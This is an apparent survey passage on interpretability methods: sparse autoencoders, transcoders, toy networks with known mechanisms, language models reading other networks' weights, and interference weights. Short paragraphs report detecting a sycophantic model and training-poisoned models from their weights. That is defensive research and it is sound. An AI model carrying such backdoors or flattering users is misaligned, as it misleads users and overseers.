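Unusual inputs cause a more basic problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

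### Features of the data or features of the model

Belrose and Rigg point out that nobody knows to what extent sparse autoencoders learn features of the model or of the data. There is a general argument that methods that decompose activations will tend to find features of the data.

If the inputs to the component with weights 2 and 5 always satisfy $x_1 = x_2$, an autoencoder trained on them will learn one feature, in the direction (1, 1). This feature describes the data well, but the component doesn't use the equality and multiplies each input by its own weight. Real text has many regularities of this kind, and they appear in the activations whether or not the model uses them.

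An autoencoder's sparsity penalty also biases which features it learns. Suppose a model stores the language of a review, English or French, separately from its tone, praise or complaint, and its later layers use each separately. An autoencoder with a feature for each of the four combinations needs only one active feature per review, while one with separate features for language and tone needs two. The penalty therefore favours combined features such as "French complaint", even though no later layer uses the combination. A layer's hidden activations also contain directions that have no effect. For example, ten neurons may together approximate the square of a number, while the next step uses only one weighted sum of them. The activations alone don't distinguish this sum from the nine other independent directions.

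Transcoders avoid the last problem because they predict the layer's output and can leave out whatever does not affect it, but they still have the first. When the inputs are positive and $x_1 = x_2$, a single feature that computes $7\,\text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2)$ has zero error, yet at (1, −1) it has the same error as the linear fit.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the score measured how well it could use that explanation to judge which tokens had activated the feature. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, though the gap was wider in small models. When each occurrence of a token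 got a new random vector, scores fell to near chance. So a high score can come from regularities in the text that pass through an untrained network.

The standard score does not detect an important difference between the two sets of features, however. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties, while those in the random copies responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

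Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. In some versions, its feature directions stayed at or near their random starting values. Among 73,728 random directions in a stream 2,304 numbers wide, the nearest to any given feature would typically be about 85 degrees away, so such an autoencoder has little chance of finding the model's own directions. The restricted versions still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

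The same researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. A fit can evidently find the true features under favourable conditions, but we can't tell from its reconstruction error whether it has.

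The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders for one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their starting point shared only 30% of their features. The learned dictionary is therefore not simply a list of the model's features.

These results cast more doubt on the usual scores than on the features themselves, some of which have better support from interventions. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 while Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, roughly as one would expect if it lost the 6 but kept the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which has no such simple explanation. Since partly random features did as well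 as trained ones in the editing test, an effect on the output does not show that the model's computation is organised around that feature.

### What weights leave out

But weights alone do not determine what an input means or which inputs occur. The same matrix could separate spam from ordinary mail or tumours from healthy tissue. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the single weight 7 is also the more useful description of our component. The separate weights 2 and 5 are correct, but the difference between them never affects the output.

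In Anthropic's experiments with addition, knowing which features occur made the weights easier to interpret. The fixed weights between cross-layer features are hard to interpret over the whole dictionary, because many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts asking for the sum of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense, although the weights themselves had not changed.

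Weights can give some evidence of what a feature means, because a language model's vocabulary is known. Multiplying a feature's input direction by the token embeddings shows which tokens would activate it directly. Dunefsky and colleagues used this in blind case studies, in which they tried to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they traced its activation on a hidden passage back to earlier features, whose preferred tokens were semicolons, years such as 1973, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between citations in brackets, and confirmed this when they looked at the text. They still needed a transcoder fitted to data, and recorded activations to choose which earlier features to follow.

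Text samples can also mislead about what a feature means. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one addition feature signaled that the sum ends in 5, based on what followed it in sample passages. They then plotted its activation for all 10,000 sums and found that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

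## Tests on networks whose true mechanism is known

Researchers can't check an explanation of part of a pretrained language model against the true mechanism, because they don't know what it is. If they built the network by hand or planted something in it, they can check whether an explanation gets the steps right as well as the outputs. Researchers tested bilinear layers this way with the hidden MNIST labelling rule, and they have run similar tests on transcoders.

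### A transcoder that skips a layer

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a network with weights set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

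One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both neurons are 0 if $a$ and $b$ are equal. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each of the nine values has its own dimension of the residual stream, so none are in superposition.

The researchers recorded both layers on all 16 possible inputs and trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table that used eight first-layer features. Four of them each respond to one of the four inputs whose answer is true and write the correct values for both layers. The other four detect that a pair is equal and cancel the corresponding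 intermediate values.

One such cross-layer feature computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, which equals 1 at the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 at the other fifteen inputs. It can write 1 to $e$ and $g$ in the first layer's output and 1 to $i$ in the second's. A circuit drawn from features like this has arrows from the inputs straight to $i$, and none from $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. In the real network, $i$ depends only on those four values. Setting them to zero before the second layer makes $i$ always 0, but the circuit predicts no change.

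A larger sample would not have helped, because the transcoder had already been trained on every input the network can receive. The second layer has eight inputs, $a$ to $h$, and the first four always determine the last four. The recordings therefore cannot show which of them the neuron uses, just as inputs with $x_1 = x_2$ could not separate the weights 2 and 5. The neuron's weights show that it uses $e$ to $h$, because they are 1 on each of those inputs and 0 on $a$ to $d$.

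Single-layer transcoders trained on the same data got the mechanism right. Their second-layer features had nonzero input weights only for $e$ to $h$, and activated only when the answer was true. A single-layer transcoder has to produce $i$ from features in the second layer, so it cannot skip that layer.

### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Training might produce the table because a table can have fewer active features than the network's own neurons. Those neurons would make a perfect transcoder. None is active when both pairs are equal, one is active when a single pair differs, and three are active when both differ, for an average of 1.25 over the 16 inputs. A table with one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active also has no error, but averages only 0.75. A penalty on the number of active features would therefore be lower for the table, even if training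 were perfect. The trained table averaged about two active features, more than either of these, so this difference in penalty explains the kind of error but not the exact solution.

The actual penalty also depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's outputs to all layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the vectors written by $N$ separate features would have lengths that add up to $N$. The penalty is therefore smaller when one feature writes to several layers than when separate features do. The researchers suggest adding up the lengths of a feature's outputs to each layer instead. One reader of their first online write-up had tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. That fits the count above, which favors the table even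 without this reduction in the penalty.

Other readers questioned whether the error matters. One cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for an example with inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the idea of such an example but did not accept this definition of unfaithfulness, because two programs can give the same product for every input even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole function, so the missing step may not matter. The researchers replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solves the task.

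The requested example depends on the input. Four detectors like the one above, one for each true case, add up to exactly the right value of $i$ for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. At (2, −1, 1, 1), however, the network gives $i = 1$ and the detectors give 0. The two definitions of faithfulness are also closer than the exchange suggests. Setting $e$ through $h$ to zero gives the second layer a vector it never receives in normal use, and the table makes a wrong prediction for that vector. Someone who cares only about predictions would also have to call the table wrong, as long as predictions about interventions count.

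### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

The true mechanism of a pretrained model is unknown, so evidence from such models is indirect. In cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders with the same number of features per layer, trained on all layers together for a fair comparison, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

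They then traced Gemma 2 2B's top prediction on a few dozen prompts. With cross-layer transcoders, nearly all of the contribution to the prediction came from features in the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders the contribution built up evenly with depth. This comparison is weaker because the two sets of transcoders came from different teams and may differ in other ways.

Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The single-layer transcoders contain features for lists of present-tense verbs that contribute to this prediction. These features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Steering them in the negative direction changed the prediction to "selling", and similar steering worked on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in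 the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. A reader would conclude from the single-layer graph that the model applies general grammar and adds a memorised correction, but from the cross-layer graph that it looks the answer up. The researchers accept that the second conclusion could be true, since Gemma may have memorised the licence. But the steering result shows that the verb features affect the output, so their absence from the cross-layer graph is hard to justify.

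### A memorised data point that the network never memorised

Single-layer transcoders can go wrong as well. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started from a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_k = \text{ReLU}(x_k) + \text{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data found the correct features, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each input. Olah then added a repeated data point $p$, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The layer treats $p$ like any other data point, so the transcoder had memorised $p$ instead of learning this feature from the layer's mechanism.

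Memorising $p$ takes one active feature instead of the three that the correct account needs. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product controlled whether memorised features formed.

The new feature also distorted the transcoder's features for the first three inputs, which rotated so that they would stay off at $p$. In a simplified version with round numbers, the memorising feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and writes to all three outputs, while the feature for $x_1$ computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, with matching features for $x_2$ and $x_3$. This transcoder is correct on (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), but on (1, 1, 0) it gives (½, ½, 0) where the layer gives (1, 1, 0). The mistake adds little to the average error if two of these inputs are rarely active together without the third.

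The Jacobian exposes the difference even at $p$, where the outputs agree. For the first three inputs and outputs it is

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer, raising $x_1$ changes only $y_1$. In the transcoder, it changes all three outputs.

Olah's remedy was to add this difference to the training loss:

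$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing the full matrices would take too much computation, so the method multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. The memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three inputs remained slightly rotated. The penalty makes the method a hybrid, because the fit still uses recorded inputs but must also match what the layer's weights would do to inputs near each of them. A comparison of this kind would also detect the XOR table, because when the answer is true, the real second layer has a slope of 1 for each of $e$ to $h$, while a second layer with no active features has a slope of 0.

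Olah asks readers to treat the note like early results shared at a lab meeting. A transcoder might match the Jacobian spuriously by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which alter the Jacobian while hardly being active. Superposition raises a deeper problem. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains the wanted direction and nine smaller ones that are side effects, and a perfect match would copy those too. Nobody knows in advance how much of the Jacobian to ignore, so it isn't obvious how closely a transcoder should match it in a real language model.

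### Language models that read other networks' weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked it what each network had been trained to do, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have. Several groups repeated and extended the work within weeks. These studies test how well a language model can read weights when the correct answer is known.

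The true mechanism is known best for networks whose weights a language model wrote. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra write a network of 20,486 weights that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. They then gave the weights, the game's rules and its source code to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately, and asked each to turn the network into a Python program. Both models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the network, in which the inputs for the bricks have no outgoing connections, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

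Here the programs read from the weights reproduced the networks' steps as well as their outputs, including their flaws. Programs read from three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1 in the game against about 500 for Astra's, also matched their networks in every state tested. Whether the match extends to boards that could never occur depends on the size of the weights. Astra's decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off, and the programs hold on those boards too. The network that Opus 5.5 wrote has decision weights of about 3, and simple rules describe it exactly only on boards that can occur in a game.

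Trained networks are harder. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT tests with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks, with several attempts at each and grading rules written in advance. The reading results compare as follows:

| Task, from weights alone | Astra (original) | Opus 5.5 (Kundu) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a network plays | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
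| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Name the language of a model's training text | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Find the induction heads | exact in 3 of 3 models | included in 15 of 15 runs |
| Tell which of two models flatters the user | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The lower scores for games and shapes don't show that Claude reads weights less well than Astra. When Goworek and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original networks, it named the game in 12 of 12 attempts and the shape in 8 of 9. Both models fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. The original game networks take in a map of the board, so their first-layer weights form a picture of where things are. Kundu's networks take in 128 bytes of a console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, but it named the game by recalling published lists of what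 each byte means. It recognised Pong and Freeway every time but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man.

### Structure found, meaning guessed

Induction heads provide the clearest evidence for reading mechanisms from weights. Kundu trained three small language models, one each on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English, and removed their embedding and unembedding matrices. Claude could compute with the remaining weights but could not run any part of the models. In all 15 runs, it multiplied out QK and OV matrices and looked for K-composition, although the prompt did not suggest this. Every head it named as an induction head had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. Its one consistent failure on heads was missing the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer.

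In the same sessions, Claude failed to identify the training language, answering "English" all 15 times. It estimated the effective number of characters at 75 to 100 for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the others, but explained away this useful clue. Claude also repeated one answer for networks for simple control tasks, choosing "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu had padded the networks' inputs and outputs to hide the task, and the padded shape happened to match the LunarLander task. With a different padded shape, Claude was right in all 7 answers that mentioned the padding and wrong in all 21 that did not. It recognised all ten untrained networks in the study as untrained.

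*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) more directly separated finding structure in a network's weights from identifying what its outputs mean. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and its usual order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 of a trained classifier, which left its accuracy at 82%. Claude Opus 5.5, without any tools, found from the weights that these four outputs belong together. It then named the classes as if they were in the usual order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. Given a classifier of satellite images with 99.6% accuracy, it described animal photographs and labeled the output for trees "frog".

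These are mostly single runs, and nobody could follow about 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. They still show that the errors enter in the naming. Claude found the grouping of the outputs in the weights but supplied the names from memory, so a correct name is poor evidence that it read the weights if the data set is famous. Goworek and colleagues found the same limit with networks they trained for three new games of their own design. Astra recovered the layout of the board, which a person can also see in a simple heat map, but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what.

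In the tests on flattery, by contrast, Claude succeeded where Astra had failed. Kundu trained three pairs of models with 270 million parameters. In each pair, one model answers honestly and the other repeats the user's suggestion. Claude looked for heads whose OV circuits copy answer labels such as A or B, and picked the right model every time. However, it had the embedding matrix and the vocabulary, which Astra may not have had. Its two attempts on each pair also gave the same answer for the same reason, so they count as three successes rather than six. The heads Claude named from the weights alone failed a test of whether they attend to the user's suggestion. When it could also see attention patterns on prompts it wrote, the heads it named passed in all six runs.

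Goworek and colleagues tested the method on harmful changes planted in a model. Given the weights as plain text, Astra picked out in 10 of 10 runs a small language model poisoned during training, and in 7 of 10 runs one poisoned by later training. It never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

### Repairs that do not need the mechanism

A successful repair is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because it can bypass what the network learned. Kundu gave Claude a network that drives a car in a valley and never reaches the flag on the hill. Claude saw the weights, the simulator's code and one recorded attempt, and proposed edits without being able to test them. All five replies raised success from 0% to at least 99.9%. For a second network, which hovered a spacecraft instead of landing it, Claude's edits raised success from 0% to as much as 85.6%. Claude's diagnoses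 were accurate, but none of its ten edits corrected the learned computation. Each inserted a textbook controller into a few units. Nine also switched off the trained units, and the tenth overrode them.

The largest repair in the MIT work was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Astra could test its repair on 50 batches of practice problems. It removed one direction that two middle MLP layers write, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. With the same number of batches, Claude raised the test score from 6.7% to 58.1% with an entirely different edit. It reduced all the output scores, which makes sampling more random, lowered the score of "Wait" further, and raised that of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Since two unrelated edits can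 fix the same fault, a successful edit does not show that the editor has found the fault's cause. Neither edit came from weights alone, since both models saw practice results, and Claude also saw average activations.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of such tasks that controls how often a model may run the network. On ten reading tasks with no runs allowed, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. The models did less well at repairing networks, and none came close to a repair fitted by gradient descent when the network was a language model. The Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, at distinguishing impossible edits from difficult ones. All models scored below 0.25 at compressing networks without data, a track that includes proving that certain neurons can never become active. For half of the 42 tasks, the benchmark's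 own solutions used methods unavailable to the tested models, such as fitting on sample prompts, so those tasks may not be solvable from the weights alone.

### Built networks and trained ones

The transcoder tests prove that a fit with no error can have the wrong mechanism, and that the usual penalties can push it there. They provide little evidence of how often this happens. A table for four two-valued inputs needs at most 16 entries, but one for 30 such inputs could need a billion, and the XOR researchers acknowledge that the shortcut may be impractical in larger networks. Olah's example carries over more easily because it requires only sparsity and repetition. Licences and other standard texts recur word for word across the web, so a transcoder trained on such text could give them features of their own for the same reason. But a language model may also memorise these texts, in which case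 such features would be faithful.

The weights of built and trained networks differ in ways that matter for reading them. Goworek and colleagues report that the Breakout networks written by Astra and Opus 5.5 use 4% and 6% of their weights, with typical sizes of 10 and 30. A network trained on the game uses nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. The written networks can be turned back into short programs because they began as short programs. On trained networks, reading the weights has worked dependably for narrower tasks, such as finding an induction head, where researchers already knew which matrices to multiply.

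Many tasks may have no short program to find. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images, its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same shape gives 97%.

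## Large weights that the model does not use

The Breakout networks that language models wrote use only about one weight in twenty, and each of these weights has a purpose. In a trained network, multiplying the matrices gives a virtual weight between every pair of features that connect through the residual stream, but some of the largest virtual weights have no useful effect on any text in the training data. Anyone who reads the network's weights has to work out which ones these are.

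### How overlapping features create unwanted weights

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, and a later layer only has to pass each of them on unchanged. Evenly spaced, the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad d_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

If the layer reads each feature along the direction that stores it, the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their directions. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, a weight of −0.5 to each of the others:

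$$\text{wanted: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{obtained: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The six entries of −0.5 are interference weights. No choice of directions gives the wanted matrix, because that matrix has rank 3 and a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2.

A ReLU after the layer hides the problem as long as only one feature is active:

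| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so avoiding the overlap would barely lower the training loss. When some of the unwanted weights are positive, as with five features spaced around a circle, the ReLU also needs a negative bias to suppress the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that suppressing interference this way also shrinks the true values.

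Finding better features would not remove the entries of −0.5, because we already know all three features exactly in this example. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition and think it may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model instead of one prompt at a time.

### What counts as interference

To study the effect, Olah and colleagues trained small networks for which they knew the correct weights. One network passes 100 features through 20 dimensions and should return them unchanged. They trained this network twice, from different random starting points. The wanted weights were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

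In a harder case, a network passes 128 features through 16 dimensions and has to approximate $\text{ReLU}(Ax - 0.1)$, where $A$ is a known matrix of mostly zeros. The wanted and unwanted weights overlap in size, so discarding the small weights does not separate the two. The same overlap seems to occur in real models. In the one-layer language model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64 text, which encodes files as letters and digits, has some connections that make sense and others of similar size that do not.

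The note proposes two definitions of interference. The first is a weight's actual value minus its ideal value. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. These definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the trained network has 0.6, the connection has −0.4 of interference under the first definition but none under the second, because removing the connection would raise the loss. The second definition is easier to apply to a real model, since nobody knows the ideal weights.

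Testing each ordered pair of features separately still takes too much compute for a large model. A dictionary of 30 million features has 900 trillion such pairs.

### Rescaling weights by how often features are active together

Ameisen and colleagues found interference in the cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer research model. One of its features makes the model more likely to name a game, but many of that feature's largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. To test how common this was, they took 1,000 features and searched about 150 million tokens for pairs that were active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. The original appendix describes the 18-layer model, although later work cites this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

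They call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, since the sample may have missed the tokens on which these weights matter. A pair of features that never occurs together in 150 million tokens could still do so as often as once in 50 million, by the 3/n rule for events missing from a sample.

Besides keeping only the addition features, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they tried a remedy that keeps all the features and rescales each weight with activation statistics. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their activations. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

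$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\; V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in the sample and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 if the later feature is active and 0 if not. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so a second version, the target-weighted expected residual attribution or TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the later feature is strongly active:

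$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

Suppose activations are always 0 or 1. A weight of 3 between features that are active together on one token in a million has an ERA of 0.000003. A weight of 0.2 between features that are active together on one token in a thousand has an ERA of 0.0002, which is almost 70 times as large. TWERA can reverse this order because it divides by how often the later feature is active. If the later feature of the rare pair is active only when the earlier one is, the weight of 3 keeps its full value. If the later feature of the common pair is active on one token in a hundred, the weight of 0.2 falls to 0.02.

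Sorting by TWERA made many more of the game feature's top connections interpretable. But it also moves many connections with tiny virtual weights up the ranking, mainly because the two features are often active together. Both scores also fail for inhibition. If a negative weight is strong enough to keep the later feature off whenever the earlier one is on, the two are never active together, so both scores are zero despite the weight's strong effect.

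*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the harder toy network, with one of its two matrices frozen, and compared ways of finding the wanted weights. Raw size, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of joint activation all did much worse than two methods that use the gradient of the loss. One of these, a learned mask, gives every weight a score and trains the scores so that the network works as well as possible when only the highest-scoring weights are kept, however many that is. Removing the lowest-scoring weights lowered the loss below that of the intact network, as one would expect if some weights are harmful. The two gradient methods use more information from data than ERA does, since they measure how a weight affects the loss and not just when its features are active.

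### A transformer small enough to test

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a language model trained on ordinary English text and code. The 2.9-million-parameter model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so the path expansion turns each route through it into a fixed product of matrices.

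They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. Tokens and positions together make 5,120 possible inputs, which gives the following numbers of virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21 million |
| Input to logit, through one of the four heads | 84 million |
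| Input to feature, directly | 21 million |
| Input to feature, through one of the four heads | 84 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to input, as attention scores in the four heads | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error added back, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Connections to and from features depend on a fitted transcoder, but the direct connections from tokens to logits come from the weights alone, so the transcoder cannot be the cause of any interference in them.

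The researchers then measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the amounts the weight adds to each logit, and $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance of these amounts under the model's output probabilities $p$. The formula approximates how much the output distributions with and without the weight differ, as measured by KL divergence. It uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

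Many weights affect only one logit. If a source with activation $s$ has a weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

A large weight therefore has little effect if the model assigns the token almost no probability whenever the source is active. With $s = 1$, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.00001 contributes 0.00008 to the average. A weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.2 contributes 0.32, which is 4,000 times as much.

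Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For the same kind of weight, with $t$ for the token that really comes next,

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j = t) + \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big)\big]$$

For a positive weight, the logarithm is always negative, because removing the weight leaves more probability for the other tokens. Only the term $s\,w$ can offset this, and it applies only when $j$ is the correct token. So if a token never follows the source, a positive weight to it is harmful every time it acts.

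Turner and colleagues calculated the effectiveness of all the virtual weights on 537 million tokens of training text. Measuring helpfulness takes more data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. For connections inside the model, helpfulness also has no formula that is quick to compute. They therefore used a billion tokens to estimate it for random samples of weights.

### A large harmful weight and a large helpful one

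The training text contains academic titles in capitals, with words such as ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model can predict the final "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. By the formula above, this weight can only raise the loss. Turner and colleagues see no reason why it would be large if training had set the virtual weights directly, so it is probably large because the tokens share 256 dimensions.

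The weight does little damage because other paths through the model lower the logit of "utions" at the same time. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of the highest among weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible endings in capital letters.

The size of a weight can also be a good guide to whether the model uses it. In one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights raise the East Asian full stop and the bytes with which Chinese characters begin. The strongest negative weights lower tokens in Latin script, such as " European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

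Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

A large weight can also mislead when another path cancels its effect. One feature responds strongly only to line breaks, mostly in blocks of program code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving little more than a constant. A reader who looked only at the largest weights could wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The important weights are the negative ones from other whitespace characters, such as spaces, which stop the feature from responding to those characters. Attention supplies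 the evidence that the text is code. The line break itself has only a weak positive weight.

### How many weights can go

Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training apparently corrects harmful weights that have a large effect on the output and leaves those that have a small effect. There is no clear boundary between effective and ineffective weights. For the weights from "IN" to the logits, effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude without a gap.

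Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for scoring:

| Share removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

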